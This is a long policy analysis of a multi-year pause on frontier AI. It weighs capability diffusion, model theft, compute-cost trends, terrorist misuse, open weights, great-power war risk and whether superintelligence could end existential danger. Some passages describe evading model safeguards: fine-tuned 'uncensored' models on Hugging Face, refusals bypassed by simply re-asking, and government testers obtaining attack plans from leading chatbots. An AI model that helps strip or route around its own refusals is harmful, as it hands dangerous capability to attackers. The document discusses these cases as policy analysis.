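
The pause leaves defenders worse off if the others keep their pace, because the ability still spreads on the same date, but without warning. If the others slow to half speed, defenders get an extra year, and they gain more time for more advanced abilities. For example, without a pause, anyone could download an ability two years beyond the frozen models by July 2029. With a pause and the others working at half speed, that wouldn't happen until January 2032.

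The followers might not publish their weights right away. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta has moved from open-weight models to a closed one, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. A company in the lead has a valuable model to sell, so it has less reason to give it away. Defenders might then get some warning again, if a developer outside the agreement chose to give it.

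In the earlier invented example of rising AI risk, the total interim danger was 3.0% without a halt and 5.8% with a full ten-year one. If only the leaders pause, and the others need a year to catch up and then advance at half speed, superintelligence arrives after nine years instead of four. The annual risk stays at 0.3% for two years and then rises by 0.15 points a year, so the total is about 6.7%.

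In this example, the partial pause produces more interim danger than the full one and gives safety research five years instead of ten. That research would help only if the developer that builds superintelligence used it, and that developer would be one that had refused to join the pause.

### Copying and theft

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a better one. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly, @IT reports. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several of China's leading laboratories deny relying on distillation. According to the article, Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. Together with tighter rules on renting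 advanced chips, these measures could widen China's lag, now three to six months, to about nine.

That estimate is a journalist's projection, but if it is roughly right, the leaders can slow their followers without stopping their own work. A pause would do little to slow copying at first, because the leaders' frozen models would stay on sale. Once followers caught up, though, they would have little left to copy, which is one reason to expect them to catch up faster than they then pull ahead.

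A rival that steals a model can run and alter it without the developer's safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on panels where experts treated theft as a strategic and geopolitical danger, because many kinds of people could adapt a stolen model or use it as a weapon.

A full pause makes each theft more valuable, because a stolen model would remain among the best for the length of a ten-year halt instead of going out of date within a year or so. Thieves also have longer to try. If they had a 2% chance each year of stealing a particular model, they would have an 18% chance over the decade. A pause would also help security staff, who could spend years protecting the same model instead of a new one every few months.

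In a partial pause, the frozen models soon lose their value to thieves, because nobody needs to steal a model once an equally good one is free to download. The risk of theft from the three companies would be greatest in the first months of the pause. Thieves would then turn to whichever developers had overtaken those companies.

### How quickly the cost falls

The price of a given ability can keep falling even if no developer publishes or loses a model, because better chips supply more computation for the same money and better methods produce a more capable model from the same computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. Smaller developers can afford abilities that once needed a huge budget (the access effect), and each budget buys a better model than before (the performance effect).

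The developers with the most money therefore usually stay ahead, even as older abilities spread. They also tend to discover new dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their lead for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

The leading developers' advantage shrinks if the best models reach a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer buys much of an advantage. The ceilings in the paper are technical or practical, but a pause would limit the leaders in much the same way. In a full pause, more and more developers would reach the ceiling and none would be allowed above it, whereas in a partial pause, developers the pause doesn't cover could go past it.

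Companies at the capability ceiling could still defend people by running more copies of their models than an attacker can. This might work well for finding software flaws. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

How much cheaper an ability becomes depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose training an ability now takes 10^26 operations and costs $100 million. The table shows what the same ability would take after five years. The last column adds cheaper chips, assuming that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips keeps doubling every two years.

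| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after five years | Cost at today's chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | $13 million | $2.3 million |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | $410,000 | $73,000 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10^22 | $13,000 | $2,300 |
| Sixteenfold | 10^20 | $95 | $17 |

After five years at a threefold rate, a small company could afford the ability. At the sixteenfold rate, almost anyone could, and the ability would take about as much computation as AlphaFold, the 2020 model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

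The threefold rate is close to what researchers have measured. In image recognition, one study cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the computation needed for a fixed score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Another, covering 2012 to 2019, implies an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, or about a 3.2-fold improvement a year, but part of that gain came from cheaper hardware.

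The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are hypothetical and faster than any of these measurements, though they might become realistic if AI took over much of the research. All the rates may also overstate how easily capable models spread, because a large training run takes skilled engineers and suitable data as well as chips. And a rate measured on image classifiers may not apply to the abilities that make a model dangerous.

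Efficiency research would probably slow down in a pause, because the largest companies attract many of the best researchers, have the most computation for testing ideas and often discover improvements first. In the 1.5-fold row, the ability would cost $2.3 million after five years instead of $73,000, which would be too expensive for most individuals and small groups.

Developers outside the pause would still continue their research, and the paused companies would still want to make their existing models cheaper to run. Leading developers no longer publish many of their methods, and Pilz and colleagues write that improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. The pause might help spread the paused companies' secrets this way, because researchers who had lost their most interesting work might move to a company that was still doing it.

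A pause by the leaders therefore probably slows the fall in cost, but by an unknown amount. A treaty that limits the computation used in training would have to lower its limit repeatedly as methods improve. Lowering the limit would not affect models already published.

### Mistakes that could arm a terrorist

Terrorists do not have to train a model, or have one as capable as the best, to use AI in an attack. In the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major terrorist attack that uses AI. They end by describing two hypothetical attacks and making nine falsifiable predictions.

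In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

A developer can make the mistake of trying to get as much useful work as possible from a model, because one that helps with legitimate virology can probably help someone make a pathogen too. Casper would remove much of the dangerous biology from the training data, train the model thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, monitor its conversations and restrict suspicious users. He thinks these measures work well together, but that some developers use too few of them.

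Even the best-known companies have gaps in their safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave viable plans for terrorist attacks to investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which published its findings on 18 November 2026. A pause by the leading companies would leave these products in use, but it would also free staff to improve the safeguards, which could reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities by this route.

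Distributors can make an open-weight model's safeguards irrelevant by hosting altered versions of it. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face with the right keywords finds about 15,000 models with alterations intended to stop them refusing harmful requests. Such an alteration costs a few thousand dollars at most. A distributor could decline to host the altered versions, but people who already had copies could still share them elsewhere.

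Governments may lack the people and money to respond. Panels covered in a Federation of American Scientists report concluded that under-resourced public institutions are largely responsible for overseeing AI and handling crises, while most of the expertise is in private companies. The panels also thought that liability rules often reward companies for letting risks build up.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that dangerous AI abilities that can exist end up spreading widely, so "something's eventually going to happen." He thinks the risks will be credible within a year or two, if they aren't already. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there have been no major incidents and less research is public.

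Others expect a more gradual effect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has so far used AI in a way that fits this prediction. In Homeland Security News Wire, a researcher describes interviews with 27 former members. Interviewees said the group had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones.

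These accounts are compatible, since many small improvements could still lead to an attack that kills 50 people. Even if such an attack were almost certain during a ten-year halt, it would be far smaller than the epidemics in the biological forecasts and would add little to the risk of extinction.

### The dispute over open weights

A developer that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. The developer can train the model to refuse before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, says the safeguards on all open-weight models can probably be removed.

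Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American testers develop attacks without objecting. Removing dangerous biology from the training data should work better once a model is published, because the model contains less dangerous information, but someone who has the removed papers could later train the model on them.

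Running a published model can also be cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. The largest open-weight models are too big to run on most people's computers, so their users have to rent hardware, and a cloud company that monitors for misuse could notice some of it.

Supporters of open weights have good arguments too. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Nobody else can change or withdraw its copy afterwards. Safety researchers need access to weights for some experiments, including some of AISI's. Defenders under attack need models that will not refuse to help them, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

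Open weights also limit how much a few companies and governments can control. In a long pause without them, the paused companies would decide who could use the strongest permitted models, and on what terms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, according to @IT. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, as Nvidia does because it sells more chips if more people run their own models, but that does not make the worry about concentrated power wrong.

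The two sides disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can repair the software flaws that a published model finds. Casper expects the first open-weight models with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 to cause a temporary shock. The case for early publication is weaker in biology. Some critics reply that biological weapons involve far greater practical obstacles than cyberattacks, and the 2025 novice trial offers some support for this. But if a published model did overcome those obstacles, nobody could recall it.

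In a draft paper on AI security policy, ekr (2026) argues that people need both hosted and open-weight models from developers they can trust, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously. If a partial pause stops the trusted developers, the newest open-weight models will come from others. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had already risen from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Buyers who distrust Chinese models have some choice, because the French company Mistral has published the weights of its Large 4 (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*).

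The paused companies could widen that choice by publishing their own older models once equally capable ones were public. This would add little danger as long as they tested biological ability separately, since a model that is no better than other public models at programming could still be better at helping someone make a virus.

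## Whether a long delay makes conflict between states more likely

Governments would still be rivals during a halt, with the same armies and much the same AI. For ten years, each would have to trust that no other was secretly building something better. A war between great powers could kill more people than any terrorist attack, so even a small rise in its yearly probability would be a serious drawback of delay. But without a halt, an open race towards superintelligence could also lead to war.

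### How waiting could lead to war

The country in the lead may decide to act before it loses that lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He also said China was probably many years behind. A ten-year halt might give China enough time to catch up. An American president in 2033 could then have to choose between leaving the agreement while the US still had a small lead and staying until the lead was gone.

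A leading state could also attack to protect its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, which gives some reason to think governments will tolerate losing a lead.

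Governments may also fear that a rival will break the agreement. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's frozen models in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, and matching a frozen model is a long way from building superintelligence. But suspicion can do harm even if nobody is cheating, because a government that cannot rule out secret research abroad has a reason to start its own. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite a convention against it, partly because the convention had no effective means of verification.

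Armies could keep finding new uses for the permitted models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If both sides decide faster, each has less time to check whether a warning of attack is false. Liao adds that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war, so any yearly figure for this danger would be little better than a guess.

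AI might also threaten the weapons that deter a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences work. Partial success would not matter much. If a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If the chance for each rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is 35%, and the country may feel it has to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack. A single breakthrough in sensors could expose all the submarines at once, so the danger might arrive more suddenly. A halt would postpone breakthroughs that need better general-purpose AI, but not those that engineers can achieve with existing models and specialised software.

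The last danger is enforcement. Carlsmith thinks even a cooperative agreement may need the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes, in case a member throws out the inspectors. The more a coalition relies on such threats, the greater the risk of a war between great powers.

### How waiting could make war less likely

During a successful halt, no government has to fear that a rival is months away from overwhelming military superiority. Carlsmith points out that this gives governments a reason to join even if they doubt that misaligned AI is dangerous, since they might still fear another country's bid for supremacy or a war to stop it.

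Time also helps because building trust between rivals takes slow, practical work. Inspectors need access to data centres, and officials need to know whom to call when something goes wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents to it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent those days assuming the US government was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, and that this makes escalation between great powers more likely.

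### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could hold one another back without lengthy treaty negotiations. They argue that a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Any state planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect others to stop it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

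"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious actions a government could take against a rival's AI project. Its spies would first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders would then secretly corrupt the training data or the model itself, and the developers might blame the poor result on bad luck because training is hard to predict. If that fails, the government could openly attack the cooling or power systems with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

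To keep sabotage of rival AI projects from growing into a general war, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make clear in advance what each step of escalation means. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. An AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

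Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. But MAIM would also postpone superintelligence, and it works better with some of the inspections a moratorium would need. Carlsmith suggests that members of a treaty might deliberately build their approved data centres where the others could attack them if the agreement collapsed. They disagree mostly about how much a delay can rely on threats.

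Carlsmith considers deterrence by sabotage dangerously unstable because it depends on states being unable to defend their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it.

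This is a good answer for a short race but a poor one for a ten-year halt. If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten. The underground one would come too late for a race that ends in four years, but it could be ready before the halt is over. Better methods would also reduce the hardware a secret project had to put underground. Meanwhile, developers would be fixing flaws in their software, which could make cyber sabotage harder and leave missiles as the main threat. A government that saw a rival building underground would have to decide whether to attack before the work was finished.

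Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also say the standoff should not last for decades. The danger of the standoff depends on how often states have to carry out their threats. If enforcing a halt took one serious act of sabotage a year, and each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk of war over ten years would be 9.6%. If the threat of sabotage were enough, the risk could be far lower.

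### Carlsmith's two-country race

Carlsmith imagines a government that sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between one the government would lead and one its rival would lead.

Whether this government should rush depends on how much it values each outcome, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose it scores extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and a world it leads at 100. The value of each case is its score multiplied by the chance of survival. Rushing alone is worth 50% of 100, or 50. Letting the rival rush alone is worth 40% of 50, or 20. If neither rushes, the value is 90% of 75, or 67.5. If both rush and each is equally likely to finish first, the value is the average of 50 and 20, or 35.

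| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Government rushes | 50 | 35 |

The government does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or rushing. If the rival reasons the same way, the situation is stable when both hold back and also when both rush, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. A prisoner's dilemma is worse because each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer that neither did.

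With these scores, the government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. If inspections give each side an 80% chance of catching the other's secret project early enough to turn it into an even race, that threshold falls to about 9%, because a cheater gains less and a country that trusted the wrong rival loses less.

Restraint could even be the only stable choice. Carlsmith notes that a second country's attempt to build superintelligence may add to the risk of extinction, because one country's safety work can fail when the other's succeeds. If both countries build it and their risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 80%. A country whose rival rushes then gets a payoff of 15 from rushing too, compared with 20 from holding back.

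Dread of the rival is one of several things that can end the stag hunt. If the government considers a world led by its rival as bad as extinction, and a shared world worth 50, holding back together is worth 45 while rushing alone is still worth 50, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. On this scale, that happens when the government values a rival-led world at less than about 11. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

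It is even worse if a government doesn't believe in the danger. If it sees no risk of extinction and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it values the race at 80 and a shared world at 75, so it would refuse to sign even if inspectors could guarantee its rival's compliance. Carlsmith says that such a player makes the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about misalignment that convinced the right people might therefore make an agreement more likely than better inspections would.

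Expectations can also become self-fulfilling. If a government announces that its rival will certainly cheat, the rival has a reason to prepare for a race. Both sides also have to keep expecting each other to comply for as long as the halt lasts. A halt signed in January 2027 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. If each election had a 15% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have a 28% chance of ending that way.

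### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is reasonable for a company in a stag hunt that expects the others to rush, since stopping alone might only give them the lead. But if every company waits for a comfortable lead, none will stop when the race is close. In September, several company heads publicly supported slowing down, which may have made restraint look more likely again, though such statements are much easier to reverse than a treaty.

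The United States and China made some progress on communication. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

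Bessent described the aims of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November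 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover much more if both governments kept to it, but neither has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China's foreign ministry announced that there would be an action plan on "strategic stability" but gave no details or timetable, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The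 two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these agreements limits how powerful AI may become, so they are weak evidence that either government would accept a halt. With or without a halt, an incident channel could stop an accident like the Hugging Face attack from becoming an international crisis, provided the company responsible discovered the cause and told its government quickly.

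### War during a delay and war during a race

The risk of war during and after a delay counts against delay only to the extent that it exceeds the risk in an unrestrained race. In such a race, the danger of war is probably greatest near the end, when one country seems about to gain a decisive advantage and its rivals have little time left to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an American project to build superintelligence for strategic dominance would typically lead to extreme escalation, because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait to learn whether the project had succeeded. A halt postpones this danger but does not remove it, because the race may resume afterwards.

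As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a war over AI is 0.5% in the first year of a four-year race and rises by half a percentage point each year, reaching 2% in the fourth. The total chance of war over the four years is then 4.9%. The table adds a ten-year halt before the race. In the last column, governments use the halt to set up inspections and communications that halve the danger of the race.

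| Chance of a war over AI during the halt | Total if the later race is just as dangerous | Total if the later race is half as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5% a year | 9.6% | 7.2% |

The halt makes war less likely overall only if it is fairly calm and makes the later race safer. Ten years of mutual suspicion would add to the danger even if diplomats achieved a lot. A halt that ended in a joint project or an orderly series of approvals would turn out better, because the race might then never resume. The outcome would be worse if the halt collapsed in its third year with several secret projects already under way.

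Wars unrelated to AI should be considered separately. China and the United States could fight over Taiwan whether or not anyone halts AI, and calculations like Carlsmith's already include that danger in the background risk. But Taiwan is central to making AI chips, so a contest over AI could make a war over the island more likely, which makes the two kinds of risk harder to separate.

Most wars between great powers would also fall short of an existential catastrophe. In the table's worst case, the halt raises the chance of war by 4.7 percentage points, which would add about 0.5 points of existential risk if one such war in ten ended in extinction or permanent collapse. In the earlier example with a 20% risk from superintelligence, ten years of research improved the chance of a good outcome by about 12 points when the background hazard was low. The added danger of war would cancel only a small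 part of that gain, unless research went much more slowly than the example assumes. The higher chance of war matters much more to someone who mainly wants to prevent mass death.

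## Whether only superintelligence could end the danger

Opponents of a long delay object that it would prolong the dangers of misuse and rivalry, which they expect superintelligence to end. Their objection depends on that expectation, because if the world were just as dangerous after superintelligence, reaching it sooner would not make anyone safer.

People often confuse three claims about a safe superintelligence: that it could be sufficient to end the danger, that it is necessary because nothing else would ever work, and that it is the quickest way to do it. An antibiotic, for example, can be sufficient to cure an infection, and the quickest cure, even if the patient would eventually have recovered without it.

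### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets, a species might discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy itself, and then either learn to limit what it does or die out. He called the dangerous period the time of perils. The modern hypothesis is that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

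The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and, like Sagan, blamed the danger on humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that people usually take this hypothesis as a reason to slow technology down. But the hypothesis also implies a safer future, which the argument against delay depends on.

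### How far the danger has to fall

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much the value of reducing risk now depends on risk falling later. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − r)/r, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because the cut at 20% removes much more risk but protects a much shorter future.

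People who think the danger is very high therefore can't claim that reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to fall later. The table gives the value Thorstad calculates, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the perils last for a limited time.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
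|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk now has very large value only if the perils end soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should put great effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she has.

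The case against delay can work with a much smaller fall in the danger. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive until 2100 has some reason to hurry even if superintelligence would only halve the yearly risk. Thorstad's condition applies to people who appeal to the millions of years that might follow, including supporters of delay, because if the danger never falls, preventing an AI takeover also protects only a short future.

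Thorstad doubts most of the reasons for expecting existential risk to fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will be more powerful still, so their own reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to their governments. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a very small part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that it would protect them from a hostile superintelligence, since one that controlled the Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars.

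He leaves out the possibility that AI could end the perils, because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. His argument therefore makes superintelligence look more important to anyone who still expects the danger to fall, but it gives no evidence that superintelligence would make the danger fall.

Some readers of his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought a large fall in risk was less surprising than he suggested. One argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, or humans would not be here, so if it is high now, it has risen and could fall again. Another replied that a rising trend or a slow oscillation would also fit that history, and could keep the risk high for a long time. A third noted that engineers routinely make machines, such as aircraft, thousands of times less likely to fail. But few people try to make an aircraft crash,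 while a future civilisation may contain many people able to destroy it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it cannot be uninvented.

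Bostrom shows what a black ball might be like by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long, because physics students would rediscover it. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

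Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would be willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so a black ball need not cause an existential catastrophe.

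An example with invented numbers shows how good prevention might have to be. Suppose 50 million people could use such a technology, five of them want to destroy civilisation, and each of the five tries once every ten years. The world then faces an average of one attempt every two years. If police stop 99% of attempts and the rest succeed, the risk of destruction is about 0.5% a year. To reduce that risk to 0.01% a year, police would have to stop 99.98% of attempts.

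Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't imply that only superintelligence could protect us. The remedies he proposes are much stronger policing and global governance, including real-time surveillance of the whole world if governments want protection against every kind of "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He adds that in some cases the protection would have to be in place before the technology is invented. A halt on AI would probably slow the search for dangerous biology but not stop it, so a coalition could still be unprotected in the eighth year of the halt.

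### What an aligned superintelligence would add

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise governments on the consequences of major decisions, help them avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. For example, it might detect a secret weapons programme that human inspectors had missed, or design a vaccine before an outbreak spread far.

Some of these benefits, such as vaccines, work even if governments are unwise. Advice is less reliable because governments have to take it, and a president who ignores his own epidemiologists might ignore a superintelligence too. To end the danger, a superintelligence would therefore need either defences strong enough to protect people whatever anyone did, or the power to stop anyone who ignored its advice.

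In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Dickens argues that an AI could speed up biology safely only by making it impossible for any human to use the new knowledge for a weapon. He does not see how it could do so unless AI did all the science, and he asks how AI could stop humans from building a pathogen if they remain in control.

Dickens considers leaving the job to governments, but thinks AI would make it harder for them by speeding up science. He also imagines an elected government that controls the AI while the AI controls everyone else. People would then have a say in their own lives only when they voted. He would not call this a happy ending, though he can imagine much worse outcomes.

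One reader replied that armed police are already a fairly successful countermeasure. Another suggested AI systems that monitored only biological work, with checks on whoever ran them. These replies are persuasive if a weapon needs rare equipment, since an AI that monitored every DNA synthesiser would hardly affect most people's lives. But if a weapon needed only common materials, as in Bostrom's story of the glass and the battery, the AI would have to monitor every kitchen. Dickens's dilemma is therefore most serious in this second case, because ordinary policing would be least able to cope with such weapons.

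Strong defences would ease the dilemma, since people who could not catch a disease would have less need to monitor everyone who might make one. Dickens pays little attention to this possibility. He also raises the problem that nobody knows how to specify what a superintelligence should do. If people asked a much smarter AI, they might be unable to tell whether its answer was right.

Control of a superintelligence could also lead to a new existential catastrophe, a permanent tyranny. Suppose a superintelligence would remove a 0.5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, but there was a 5% chance that whoever controlled it would use it to rule the world permanently. It would take about ten years without the original risk to offset the risk of tyranny. A delay could help if governments used it to agree on who would control the system and how others could restrain them.

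### Danger in the years that follow

Even without a tyranny, the danger might not end as soon as someone builds a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith says it would not surprise him if the following years were still dangerous, though he does not predict it. He also thinks superintelligence could create new threats. For example, states might fight over who controlled it, or someone might use its discoveries to build a weapon before defences were ready.

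A fixed period of danger after superintelligence would not reduce the risk that delay adds. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% a year for twenty years after superintelligence and then fell to zero, a ten-year delay would still add ten years of hazard at 0.5% a year. Delay would add less risk only if the danger lasts indefinitely or people can reduce it while they wait.

Some danger might never go away. Dickens considers a future in which individuals own galaxies, and suggests, not very seriously, that one owner might turn a few planets into an army of lethal nanomachines and send it out at nearly the speed of light. Such speculation can't support an estimate, but it is a reasonable objection to the assumption that more powerful technology will always favour defenders.

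### Becoming rich enough to be careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe how the danger could fall without superintelligence. In their model, technology makes society richer but may also make it more dangerous, and society chooses how much consumption to give up to reduce risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety.

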